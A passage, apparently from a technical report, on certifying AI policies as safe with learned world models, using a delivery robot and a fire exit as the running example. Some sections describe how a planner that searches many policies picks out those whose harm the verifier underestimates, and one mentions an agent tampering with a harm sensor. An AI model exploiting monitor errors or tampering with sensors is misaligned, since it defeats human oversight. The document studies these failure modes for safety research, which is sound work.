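| A in a quarter of runs | 0.02 | 0.05 | Passes | Passes |
| Always B | 0.02 | 0 | Passes | Passes |

The certificate for "always A" is ten times too low, although the proof contains no mistake. Testing the detector's average prediction on the company's records wouldn't reveal the error, because the exit was blocked in 2 per cent of the recorded runs and the detector predicts 2 per cent. The developer would have to check the two routes separately or try "always A" in the building.

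The detector can also overestimate the probability of a blocked exit. If route A made up a share *q* of the training runs and the checked policy takes it in a share *p*, the detector estimates 0.2*q* when the true probability is 0.2*p*. Had half the training runs used route A, the verifier would have certified 0.10 for every policy and rejected "always B", which never blocks the exit. A detector that can only output yes or no might do more harm. With blocked exits in 2 per cent of the runs, "clear" is the output most often correct, and the certified probability would be 0 for every policy.

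In this example, the developer could fix the problem by giving the detector the robot's route as well as the model's state. In a longer task, the action that caused the harm may have happened many steps earlier. The model would then have to retain information about that action, and training on reward alone doesn't ensure that it will.

### Missing terms and wrong terms

Before the developer attached the detector, the verifier would have stopped at the word "blocked", as a compiler stops at an undefined name. The detector gives "blocked" a value in every state, so the proof now goes through, which hides a failure that would have been obvious before.

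A verifier can't detect that a term is wrong, but people can by using labelled data from the real building. If the records include one run with a blocked exit and one with a clear exit, and the model gives both the same internal state, no detector that reads only that state can be right about both. The guarantees in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) require that real situations sharing a latent state, the model's compressed internal state, also share every label the specification uses. A developer could test this condition on labelled data before attempting any proof.

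A more cautious developer might count a merged state as blocked if any of the situations in it has a blocked exit. This is a conservative over-approximation, so it will never pass an unsafe policy. But every delivery ends in the merged state, so every policy would get a probability of 1 of ending with a blocked exit, and the robot could never leave the depot. A more cautious verifier can't restore the lost distinction, so the developer needs a different model.

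### When the reward includes the harm

Perhaps the company could solve the problem by deducting points for each blocked exit. If it deducts 5, route A earns 10 in four runs out of five and 5 in the fifth, which averages 9, the same as route B. But a proper value-equivalent model only has to get this average right, so it could give route A a guaranteed reward of 9 and no blocked exits.

The deduction affects the model only through its average. Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023) study this limitation in general in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. They consider risk measures, which turn the whole range of possible total rewards into one score. One example is conditional value at risk, the average total reward over a chosen share of outcomes, such as the worst fifth. By that measure, route A scores 5 in reality and 9 in the model.

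Their theorem shows that if planning by a risk measure in a proper value-equivalent model is always reliable, that measure must be an increasing function of the average reward. Reliable here means that, in every environment, a policy that is optimal by the measure in any such model is also optimal by it in reality. Planning by other measures may still work in some cases, but no other measure is safe in every case.

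The proof uses a risk measure that gives different scores to two reward distributions with the same average, and an environment in which one action leads to the first distribution and another action to the second. A model that replaces both distributions with their shared average is proper value equivalent, but it makes the two actions look equally good, so a planner may choose the worse one.

Kastner and colleagues give an example in which one action always earns a total of 0 and the other earns anything between −2 and 2, with every total equally likely. The model assigns 0 to both. For the second action, the true average is −1 over the worst half of outcomes and −1.8 over the worst tenth, so the model's error grows as the planner gives more weight to rare bad outcomes. The paper also states a general lower bound on the resulting loss. The worked example is more reliable than this bound,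 because the formula as printed gives a positive loss even when the risk measure is the plain average, a case in which the earlier theorem rules out any loss.

They suggest two repairs. The first is to train a model to match the entire distribution of total reward for every policy. Such a model is sufficient for planning with any risk measure, but they consider this approach intractable in practice. The second is to choose a list of statistics, such as the mean and the variance, and train the model to match those. This is sufficient for any risk measure that is a weighted sum of the chosen statistics. In three small test environments, models trained the second way led to policies with better results in the worst half of outcomes than proper value-equivalent models did.

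Neither repair helps if the reward doesn't depend on the exit, as with the robot's original reward. "Always A" then earns 10 in every run, so a model can match the whole distribution of rewards without including blocked exits.

### Training on the specification's own terms

The most direct response is to include the specification's terms in the training target from the start. Value equivalence explains why this can work. The average that the checker computes for each state of a fire-exit certificate is a Bellman update with zero reward and no discounting. If the model gives the correct update for the checked policy and the certificate's numbers, the checker will compute the same averages as it would with the true probabilities, so a certificate that is valid in the model is also valid in the world.

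This makes the model exactly adequate for one specification, but it may be wrong about everything else. In the robot example, the missing function is 1 when the exit is blocked and 0 otherwise. A model trained to predict both the reward and this function has to distinguish the two exit states. If it learns the function correctly, it gives route A a probability of 0.2 and the verifier rejects "always A".

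Delgrange and colleagues build this requirement into the model's design. Their latent states are strings of bits, and they reserve some bits for the specification's terms. The true labels go directly into those bits, so training can't discard them. In one illustration, a state has three bits, two of them reserved for "goal" and "unsafe". They tried the method on five standard control problems, including balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft. The resulting models had between 512 and 16,384 latent states, few enough for a verifier to compute the chance that the policy would fail.

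Developers could also derive the reward from the specification. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* proposes this for a warehouse robot that must eventually deliver a package while always avoiding collisions. If the reward reflects the whole rule, a model that keeps whatever affects the reward has to represent collisions. But the paper notes that learning from rules in the most common logic for such statements is intractable in general, and recommends more limited logics. Merging several rules into one reward also brings back the problem with averages, because a gain on one rule can hide a loss on another.

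An experiment in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) supports keeping the targets separate. Vakalis trained models in artificial environments where four known quantities mattered. When the target was a single value combining all four, a simple readout of the model's state recovered about 10 per cent of the variation in the quantities. When each quantity was a separate target, it recovered about 77 per cent. As Vakalis increased the number of independent predictions from one to four, the number of quantities the model retained also rose from one to four. Giving more weight to the single combined value can't make up for missing targets.

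These results come from a deliberately simple setting. A reward-trained model doesn't always lose what the reward ignores. Vakalis also found that if the quantities were visible in every image, training the model to reconstruct the images was enough for it to retain them. A robot's model that learns to reconstruct camera images might retain a fire exit that is in plain view.

The remedy ensures that the model has a correct term for "blocked", but the model may still predict badly when the exit will be blocked. Delgrange and colleagues give an upper bound on how far the model's behaviour can differ, on average, from the real system's. The bound applies only to the states that the checked policy visits. With their reported errors and a discount factor of 0.99, it is about 15 for the most accurate of the five models. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so this bound gives no assurance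 about the computed chance of failure.

The remedy also requires someone to record, for every training run, whether the exit was blocked. A company that has kept only delivery records would need a new sensor or an inspector. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a similar problem with a robot arm in cooking tasks, where an ordinary camera couldn't show the temperature. The paper's remedies, which included thermal and touch sensing, made the robot safer but more conservative.

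Each new term also takes up some of the capacity that the developer hoped to save by ignoring irrelevant details. One extra bit can double the number of states a verifier must check. If the rules change, the developer may have to relabel the data and retrain the model. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a short specification that is unlikely to change. The fire-exit rule needs one label and one bit, and with them the verifier can catch a policy that it would otherwise have certified at a tenth of its true risk.

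### Harms that nobody listed

Training on the specification's terms protects only the distinctions someone has thought to include. Suppose the robot wedges open a side door in three out of ten runs on route B, which lets strangers into the building. Nobody has noticed, so the door appears in neither the reward nor the specification, and the model may treat the open door and the closed door as the same state.

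The verifier correctly certifies that "always B" never blocks the fire exit. It doesn't report a missing term, because the door isn't in the specification. Comparing latent states with labels won't reveal the problem either, since nobody has labelled the door. The fire-exit rule also makes the harm of opening the door more common. "Always A" never opens it, but the most rewarding policy that passes takes route A in a quarter of its runs and opens the door with probability 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225.

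A model trained on a broader objective might retain the door, but a developer can't rely on that. Yu points out that a compressed state can keep enough information to reconstruct images and still lose what is needed to predict a hazard. Vakalis found a similar gap in a model trained to predict the next item in a sequence. The model could represent a certain statistic in the data but didn't learn it, and the statistic accounted for only about 0.3 per cent of the training loss. Adding a separate target for the statistic solved the problem, but a developer can do this only after deciding that the statistic matters.

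Developers could also train the model on many different rewards. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) argues that this can implicitly encode the environment's dynamics. But for the model to learn about the door, at least one reward would have to depend on it or on something it affects.

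## Where a learned model is wrong, and what that does to a safety certificate

Suppose the developer has repaired the robot's ontology, so the model has a state for the blocked exit and the fire-exit rule means the same in the model as in the building. The transition probabilities can still be wrong, because the developer has to estimate them from the runs the robot happened to make. Whether this invalidates a safety certificate depends on where the errors are.

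### The simulation lemma

A standard result called the simulation lemma relates a model's errors to its predictions about a policy. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) presents it as a comparison of one policy's value in two Markov decision processes with the same starting states. Here one process is the real world and the other is the model. For the probability that a policy π causes harm within *n* steps, the lemma gives

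|P<sub>real</sub>(π) − P<sub>model</sub>(π)| ≤ E<sub>π</sub>[*d*(*s*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>)] + … + E<sub>π</sub>[*d*(*s*<sub>n</sub>, *a*<sub>n</sub>)].

The term *d*(*s*, *a*) is the model's one-step error, the largest difference between the model's probability and the real probability for any group of next states. E<sub>π</sub> averages this error over the states and actions that occur when π runs in the real world.

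This can be shown by considering a run that follows the real world for its first few steps and the model after that. Moving the switch one step later changes the probability of harm by at most the model's average error at that step. Moving it from the first step to the last turns the model's prediction into the true probability, so the two differ by at most the sum of the errors. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves a version for discounted rewards in a similar way, by breaking the gap into one-step errors along a real trajectory.

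The original lemma uses the worst error anywhere. As *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) gives it, the value of any policy from any state differs between the two processes by at most

ε<sub>R</sub>/(1 − γ) + γε<sub>T</sub>/(2(1 − γ)²),

where ε<sub>R</sub> is the largest error in the rewards and ε<sub>T</sub> the largest error in the transition probabilities. This version covers every policy at once, but a developer would need to know the model's error even in states that nobody has visited. It is also loose over long horizons. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100 in total, yet a transition error of 0.03 gives a bound of about 149. The paper explains that the formula soon counts more misplaced probability than there is, and tightens the bound by tracking the drift step by step.

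### Why a small training error is not enough

Suppose the company has records of 1,000 runs, 990 on route B and ten on route A. The exit stayed clear in every run, though on route A this was luck, so the model predicts that neither route ever blocks it. The model's true error is 0 on route B and 0.2 on route A. Weighted by how often the data-collecting policy used each route, its average error is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002.

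For "always A", the average error is 0.2, a hundred times the training average, because the checked policy takes route A a hundred times as often as the training policy did. In general, a developer who knows only the average error on the training data has to multiply it by the largest such ratio, over every state and action the checked policy reaches, to bound the checked policy's error. This ratio measures coverage, which is how well the data include what the policy will do. If the robot had never taken route A in training, the ratio would be infinite and the training error would place no limit on the error for "always A".

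*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the lemma with one term for the model's error under the policy that collected the data and another for how far the checked policy diverges from that policy. More data from the same policy can shrink the first term but not the second. Driving records with almost no crashes raise the same difficulty, since a developer wants to know about policies that might crash.

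### The guarantee over many steps

The guarantee of (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> in Dalrymple and colleagues is about 0.90 over 100 steps and about 0.37 over 1,000 when ε is one in a thousand. Keeping it at 0.95 over 1,000 steps would require an ε of about one in 19,500. An AI system that acts for months may take many more than 1,000 steps, so a model that is almost always right at each step can still support only a weak certificate.

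Multiplying the chances of being right at each step is valid only if ε bounds the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If ε bounds only the overall chance of an error at each step, errors at different steps might fall in different runs, so the chance of a run with no errors is only guaranteed to be at least 1 − *n*ε. With 1,000 steps and ε at 0.001, that lower bound is 0, so the certificate guarantees nothing.

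The figure also depends on which policy's steps ε describes. Suppose a trip takes 100 steps, and the model is wrong on one step in a thousand on route B but one in a hundred on route A. The guarantee is then about 0.90 for "always B" and about 0.37 for "always A".

### What ten clean runs can show

If a robot's true risk of blocking the exit on route A is 0.2 per run, it has a probability of 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.11, of completing ten runs without blocking it. Such a record is therefore unlikely, but not remarkably so. A model that uses the observed frequency will set the risk to 0, and the verifier will certify every policy.

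A more careful verifier would account for the uncertainty in the estimate by using the 95 per cent upper bound on the risk. This bound is about 0.26, the risk at which ten clean runs would have a probability of 0.05. "Always A" then fails the limit of 0.05, although the records contain no blocked exits. The table shows how the verdict changes with more clean runs, if the verifier is given that route B is harmless.

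| Clean runs on route A | Probability of this record if the risk is 0.2 | 95% upper bound on the risk | Largest share of runs allowed on route A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 19% |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 36% |
| 59 | 0.000002 | 0.05 | 100% |

Certifying "always A" takes 59 runs with no blocked exit, or 93 runs if the test was planned to allow one. If the robot keeps taking route A only once in a hundred runs, getting 59 runs on that route will take about 5,900 runs in total.

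That is practical for a robot in an office. For a limit of one in a million, the same calculation requires about three million clean runs, which must be independent and take place under the conditions in which the policy will operate. The developer may also have to cause the harm to measure it. If the true risk is 0.2, the robot would block the exit about twelve times in 59 test runs. The developer can run those tests in an empty building, but there is no equivalent for a power grid or an epidemic.

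### When the planner searches the verifier's model

The discussion so far has assumed that the developer chooses a policy and then checks it. A planner that uses the verifier's model can compare thousands of policies before that check, and it will tend to select those whose harm the model underestimates.

Suppose 100 policies each block the exit with probability 0.08, and the model predicts each one's risk with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.02. A policy picked in advance has about a 7 per cent chance of having a predicted risk below the limit of 0.05. But the chance that at least one of the 100 falls below the limit is about 99.9 per cent, and the lowest prediction averages about 0.03. The verifier uses the same model, so it computes the same 0.03 for that policy and issues the certificate, although the true risk is 0.08.

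A planner that seeks reward rather than low predicted harm does no better. All 100 policies break the rule, so a policy can pass only because of an error. Even if the planner also has a safe policy that earns less, it will choose an unsafe one that has passed.

The verifier could add a safety margin. The usual 95 per cent margin for a single prediction is about 0.033 here, and it reduces to about 8 per cent the chance that any of the 100 policies passes. With 10,000 such policies, however, at least one is again almost certain to pass. A margin wide enough to cover all 10,000 predictions at once would be about 0.088, which is more than the limit, so the verifier would reject even a policy with a predicted risk of zero.

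These figures assume that the model's errors are independent across policies. If the model understates every policy's risk by the same amount, the search does not select for larger errors, and policies that share routes will share some of their errors. Giving the verifier a second model helps if its errors are unrelated to those of the planner's model. The chosen policy then gets a fresh prediction that averages 0.08, and the policy passes about 7 per cent of the time. Two models trained on the same delivery records would probably share too many errors for this to work.

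*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) proves a bound on how much reward a planner loses by using the policy that is best in the learned model instead of the one that is best in the real environment. The bound depends on the model's error in the states that each of these policies visits. The model's mistakes affect which policy is best in the model, so a developer can't collect data from the states that policy visits before knowing what the planner will choose.

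*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* gives a warehouse example of how this might happen. A delivery agent trained mostly in the main corridor finds a rarely visited shortcut that seems to offer a high reward. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because its training data doesn't include the forklifts there. The paper proposes that the verifier mark the route as uncertified, which requires some measure of the model's error in that part of the warehouse.

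### Error bounds for learned latent models

Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, derive such a measure for models that compress observations into latent states. They train the model to reduce two losses, the error in the predicted reward and the distance between the predicted and actual distributions of the next latent state. The average gap between a policy's true value and its value in the model is then at most

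(L<sub>R</sub> + γ*K*L<sub>P</sub>)/(1 − γ).

L<sub>R</sub> and L<sub>P</sub> are the two losses, averaged over the states and actions that the checked policy visits in the long run. *K* limits how steeply the predicted value can change between nearby latent states. To apply the bound to harm, one can replace the reward with a score of 1 when harm occurs. If γ is 0.99, *K* is 1, L<sub>P</sub> is 0.001 and there is no reward error, the bound is 0.099, about twice the robot's limit.

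The bound uses the right policy, but to compute it, a developer has to run that policy in the building, or in a simulator they already trust, before knowing whether it is safe. The average can also hide large model errors in rare states, where many accidents happen. When Gelada and colleagues compare the values of two individual states, they divide the model's losses by how often the policy visits each one. For a state that takes up one step in 10,000, this multiplies the losses by 10,000.

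The bound in the paper's main analysis also assumes that the model's predictions change smoothly, so that nearby latent states do not lead to widely different futures. The paper calls this assumption relatively strong. A parcel trolley a centimetre outside the exit may look nearly the same as one a centimetre inside, but only the second stops the door from opening. Measuring the transition error by total variation, the same distance as *d* in the simulation lemma, removes the smoothness assumption and requires only bounded rewards.

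Later work, including *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) and Delgrange and colleagues' 2023 paper, applied error bounds of this kind to formal verification. *Foundation World Models* finds that current error estimators are conservative and often assume fixed data or a fully explored environment. As the policy changes, the model may become less accurate in the states the policy now visits. The paper therefore proposes updating the error estimate as new data arrive and using it to limit how far ahead the planner looks.

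It also suggests building on safe policy improvement, which keeps every world model that is consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it does at least as well as the old one in all of them. According to the paper, this works when there are few enough states to list but needs a lot of data, and no practical algorithm yet uses a learned world model this way.

None of these bounds covers a distinction that the model has lost and the reward ignores. Gelada and colleagues give the example of the video game *Asteroids*, where the asteroids' colours vary at random without affecting play, so a model can treat two differently coloured scenes as one state. Likewise, if the rewards are correct, the robot's merged state "delivered" produces no loss, and the bound correctly guarantees the predicted reward whatever happens to the exit. The bound covers the exit only if the training target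 includes it.

### Exploring without a reward

Collecting better data is another way to deal with poor coverage. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, designed an algorithm that explores an environment before anyone has chosen a reward. For every state and time step, it sets a temporary reward for reaching that state at that step and trains policies to earn it. It then runs policies picked at random from those it trained, records what happens and estimates the transition probabilities. With high probability, a planner can use the resulting data to find a nearly optimal policy for any number of rewards, even ones that an adversary picks after seeing the data.

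This comes close to neutrality in accuracy, because it limits the coverage ratio for every policy at once. With *S* states, *A* actions and *H* steps in an episode, no policy visits a state-action pair more than 2*SAH* times as often as the pair appears in the collected data, provided the state can be reached with more than a small probability. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) presents an algorithm designed to reduce the error in the estimated value of any policy under any reward, which is what the verifier needs.

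Preparing for every possible goal takes much more data than preparing for one. In an environment with *S* states, *A* actions and episodes of *H* steps, the main term in the number of episodes needed for a permitted error of ε grows as *H*⁵*S*²*A*/ε². Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the factor *S*², whereas for a single reward known in advance the number grows only in proportion to *S*. With 1,000 states, the difference is roughly a factor of a thousand. Later algorithms, which *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reviews, reduce the dependence on *H* but keep a term in *S*².

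The same review describes an intermediate case that needs fewer episodes, in which the planner will face only *N* different rewards. The number of episodes then grows with *S* log *N*. For a developer with a thousand draft specifications, log *N* is about 7, while the corresponding factor for complete neutrality is *S*, the number of states. This favours a model that is adequate for a long list of specifications over one that is neutral towards every possible specification.

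Ruling out rare harms also takes much more data. Tightening the permitted error from one in a hundred to one in a million multiplies the main term by 100 million. Jin and colleagues' algorithm also ignores states that no policy can reach with more than a small probability, since such states barely affect any policy's expected reward. Ignoring them is reasonable for the robot's limit of 0.05, but not for a rule that allows a disaster at most once in a million runs.

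Exploration is also a problem, because an algorithm that tries to reach every state will try to reach those in which the fire exit is blocked. The method therefore suits a simulator or an empty test building, but data from a simulator can be no more accurate than the simulator.

Rigter and colleagues adapt reward-free exploration to learned latent models. In their analysis, an exploration policy visits the states where the model's error is largest. If the average error is small even there, it is small for every policy, which lets them bound the lost reward for any reward function. The bound multiplies the error by 4γ/(1 − γ)², or 39,600 when γ is 0.99. For the bound to guarantee a loss below 5 out of a possible 100, the model's average error would have to be below about 0.00013. Nobody can observe the exact error, so their practical algorithm estimates it. In simulated control tasks, the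 algorithm produced more robust policies than the methods they compared it with.

Reward-free exploration doesn't recover a missing distinction either. Jin and colleagues assume that the learner can observe which of the *S* states it is in. If the only states are "depot" and "delivered", the algorithm achieves full coverage by visiting both, without separating blocked exits from clear ones. Rigter and colleagues explicitly assume that every policy's value under every reward can be predicted exactly from the latent states, which amounts to assuming neutrality in content.

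### Ranges instead of estimates

With a conservative over-approximation, such as the earlier range for route A's risk, the developer doesn't need to find exact probabilities. The developer can derive such ranges from the data. With ten clean runs on route A and 990 on route B, the upper limits that hold jointly with 95 per cent confidence are about 0.31 for A and 0.004 for B.

Every policy's risk is a mixture of these two numbers. If the true values lie within the ranges, the bound holds for every mixture, so even a planner that searches a million policies can't find one that the verifier wrongly passes. The verifier allows route A in at most about 15 per cent of runs. The earlier margin had to grow with the number of policies because it covered each policy's prediction separately, whereas ranges on the transitions need to cover only the numbers in the model. This is a strong reason to put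 the uncertainty in the model rather than in the final score.

The drawback is that overestimates of risk accumulate. If the worst case adds a false risk of 0.001 at each step, the verifier will assign a harmless policy a risk of about 0.63 after 1,000 steps. On long tasks, there may be no useful policy that passes.

The ranges also protect only against errors in the numbers the model contains. In the crowded-corridor example, route A's risk averaged 0.2 but was 0.4 in crowds. A model that doesn't represent crowds might give a range of 0.15 to 0.25, and more data would only narrow it around 0.2. The verifier would still pass a policy that takes route A in a fifth of runs, and only when the corridor is crowded, although the policy's true risk is 0.08. The range would have to include 0.4 to account for crowds, and a developer who doesn't know that crowds matter has no reason to extend it that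 far.

### The Bayesian guardrail

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a check that considers many world models, which it calls theories. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it as data arrive. Before each action, a guardrail looks for a theory that is still plausible and predicts a high risk of harm, and blocks the action if that risk exceeds a threshold. The paper compares this to consulting a committee of experts, one of whom is right, and acting only if even the most pessimistic credible member considers the action safe.

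Their main result for data that may depend on the agent's earlier actions uses a cut-off α. The guardrail keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all more probable ones. Let δ be the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest risk under any remaining theory is at least the true risk at all times and for all actions.

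The robot example shows how this differs from averaging. Suppose three equally probable theories put the risk of route A at 0, 0.05 and 0.2. After ten clean runs, their probabilities are about 0.59, 0.35 and 0.06. The average predicted risk is 0.03, so a guardrail that used the average would allow route A. With δ at 0.05, α must be below about 0.017. If the developer sets α to 0.01, the third theory remains, so the highest risk is 0.2 and the guardrail blocks the route. It takes 20 clean runs in total to remove that theory.

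Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler rule for independent data, which picks the theory with the largest product of probability and predicted risk. This rule is guaranteed to be safe only after enough data, and the theorem doesn't give that amount. In the example, after ten clean runs, the rule would pick the theory with a risk of 0.05 and allow route A, even if the true risk were 0.2.

The rule with the cut-off handles poor coverage well. If the robot has never tried route A, the data can't distinguish between the three theories, so the pessimistic one stays under consideration and the guardrail blocks the route. The guarantee also holds for all actions together, so a planner can't defeat it by searching. But it applies to exact Bayesian probabilities, which are usually intractable to compute. Bengio and colleagues expect to approximate them with neural networks, and they list as an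 open problem how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the resulting risk estimate. A planner's search may therefore select for errors in an approximate guardrail, as it can with a single learned model.

The experiment tested the guardrails on a game with ten possible actions, in which a reward above a certain level made the machine explode and ended the episode. The agent had up to 25 turns and didn't know the rule that set the rewards. With a low α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which kept both explosions and rewards low. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as a guardrail that used the average prediction. At high values of α, the risk estimates were too high for most actions but usually too low for actions with a true risk of 0.5, so the overall record looked good despite errors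 about the most dangerous actions.

Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many explosions when its threshold was 0.1 per action. As the paper points out, 25 actions at that risk have about a 0.93 probability of causing an explosion. A guardrail that checks one action at a time needs a much lower threshold if the specification covers the whole run.

The result also requires the true theory to be among the candidates and to have a prior above zero. If the theories disagree about the exit's risk but none includes crowds, a learner with independent data converges on whichever theories fit the records most closely. The guardrail can then allow the policy that uses route A only in crowded conditions, as the ranges did.

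This approach can do better than the others if even one unlikely theory contains the missing distinction. In the earlier building example, the theory without the fire exit stayed 1,024 times as probable as the theory with it, so an average over the two would almost ignore the exit. The guardrail would keep the theory that includes the exit if α were below about 0.00005 with δ at 0.05. But a cut-off that low also keeps false theories that the records can't rule out, including some that predict harm from harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues list the resulting overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could reduce it.

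The learner must also learn what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories, one in which the harm signal means that harm has occurred and another in which it means that somebody has recorded harm. Both predict the same data while the recording works. If the robot's exit sensor fails, the data will start to favour the second theory, under which an unrecorded blockage is harmless. With a low enough cut-off, the guardrail keeps both theories until the first failure. While it keeps both, it could block an action that would tamper with the sensor, provided the first theory counts tampering as harm.

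## Whether training on many goals produces a complete model

A model trained for deliveries can leave out the fire exit because no delivery depends on it. If developers trained a system on a great many goals, some would depend on the exit, and the system might then have to keep track of everything. This is the strongest theoretical argument that capable AI systems will end up with goal-neutral world models even if nobody plans it. If the argument holds, a developer could take the verifier's model from the system it is meant to check.

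### The good regulator theorem

The argument goes back to cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed that any regulator that controls a system as successfully and as simply as possible must be a model of that system. At an airport, for example, the regulator is the control tower, the system is the aircraft and their fuel, and the two together determine what happens. Conant and Ashby call a regulator successful if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the same thing always happens.

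In any given state of the system, all of an optimal regulator's actions must lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common would lower the entropy, so the regulator would not be optimal. A designer can therefore simplify the regulator by keeping just one action for each state. The regulator's action is then a function of the system's state, which is all Conant and Ashby mean by a model. They accept that other regulators may do equally well without being models, but consider them unnecessarily complex.

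That is a very weak sense of "model". A delivery robot that always takes route B leaves the exit clear every time, so the entropy is zero. Its action is the same in every state of the building, which still makes it a function of the state, so the robot counts as a model of the building even though it needs no information about route A or the exit. A robot that blocked the exit on every run would also count, since low entropy only means that outcomes are uniform.

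Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, note that researchers in artificial life have built many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. They prove a different theorem, about any agent that can keep itself and its surroundings within a chosen set of good states. An observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it senses things. But the observer supplies the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial. An observer could credit "always B" with the single belief that the exit is clear, which no observation changes. A verifier can therefore infer almost nothing about what a system's model contains from the system's success at one goal.

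### Wentworth's repair

John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, finds the original paper's title and summary badly misleading and looks for conditions under which a regulator must build a model. (The original proof also assumed that chance plays no part in the outcome, a restriction that *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) removes.) In his version, the regulator first receives data about the system and keeps a summary of them. It later learns which "game" it has to play and chooses its action using only the summary and the identity of the game.

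The regulator writes the summary before it is given the game, so it has to keep whatever any of the games might need. Wentworth calls the set of games sufficiently rich if any two sets of data that justify different beliefs about the system have different best strategies in at least one game. An optimal regulator's summary must then determine the whole posterior distribution, the probability of each state of the system given the data. He also assumes a penalty for storing information, so the summary contains nothing else. A verifier doesn't need that last assumption, because extra information does no harm.

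Suppose the robot surveys the building each morning and estimates the risk of blocking the exit on route A. In the afternoon, the company announces how many points it will deduct for a blocked exit. With no deduction, the robot takes route A whatever the risk, so it can discard its estimate. With a deduction of 7, route A is worth 9.3 if the risk is 0.1 and 8.6 if the risk is 0.2, while route B is always worth 9, so the robot has to remember which risk it found. It would need to distinguish a risk of 0.10 from one of 0.11 only if the company sometimes announced a deduction between about 9.1 and 10.

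Every difference that the model is supposed to keep must therefore change the best choice for at least one goal. Including some goals that involve the exit is not enough. Wentworth's result also requires optimal decisions, which no real system makes in every game.

### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) replaces optimality with a bounded failure rate. It models the environment as a controlled Markov process, which is a Markov decision process without a reward. The process has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent always observes the current state. The robot fits this setting only if it returns to the depot after each delivery and a caretaker clears the exit.

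A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state eventually or in the next step. It can also be a set of sequences, any of which will do. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. An agent is general, up to depth *n* and with failure rate δ, if its chance of achieving each goal of depth *n* or less is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Researchers call the shortfall from the best possible chance "regret". The definition doesn't depend on how developers built or trained the agent.

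The proof recovers a transition probability by giving the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose the robot can achieve its goal in either of two ways:

- It takes route A first, and then blocks the exit on at most *k* of ten further trips by route A.
- It takes route B first, and then blocks the exit on more than *k* of ten trips by route A.

The agent's first move shows which bet it has chosen. With a true risk of 0.2, the chance of at most one blocked exit in ten trips is about 0.38, and the chance of at most two is about 0.68. An optimal agent therefore bets on "more than *k*" when *k* is 0 or 1, and on "at most *k*" when *k* is 2 or higher. Dividing the switch point, 2, by the ten trips gives an estimated risk of 0.2. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 might switch at 1, which would give an estimate of 0.1.

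A developer can measure the risk just by querying the policy for its first move, without making the ten trips or blocking the exit. This is an attraction of the method, although the agent must have learned the risk somehow, perhaps by blocking exits during training.

### How accurate the recovered model is

If *p* is the true transition probability, the estimate differs from it by at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

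A goal with 50 trips has a depth of 101, because each trip adds two sub-goals and the first move adds one. With *p* at 0.2 and δ at 0.1, the error is then at most √(0.32/90), or about 0.06. The estimate lies between 0.14 and 0.26, so the verifier can correctly reject "always A".

| True probability | Failure rate δ | Goal depth *n* | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.060 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 3,557 | 0.010 |
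| 0.2 | 0.9 | 101 | 0.179 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 10,001 | 0.018 |
| 0.000001 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.00015 |

An agent must contain an accurate model even if it succeeds only a tenth as often as it could, provided the goals are deep enough. But for rare events, the model's error can still be large relative to the true probability. In the last row, the permitted error is about 150 times the true probability. A developer who gets an estimate of zero at that depth can conclude only that the risk is below about 0.022. That is enough for the robot's limit of 0.05, but a limit of one in a million would require goals with more than two million sub-goals. Richens and colleagues note that an agent that is imperfect or limited to a finite depth may not have to learn some low-probability transitions.

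They tested a simplified version of the procedure in artificial environments with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 randomly chosen steps. After 500 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities was about 0.17 for goals of depth 10 and 0.16 for goals of depth 600. After 10,000 steps, the error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.032 at depth 100, then hardly changed, because testing with deeper goals can't recover more than the agent has learned.

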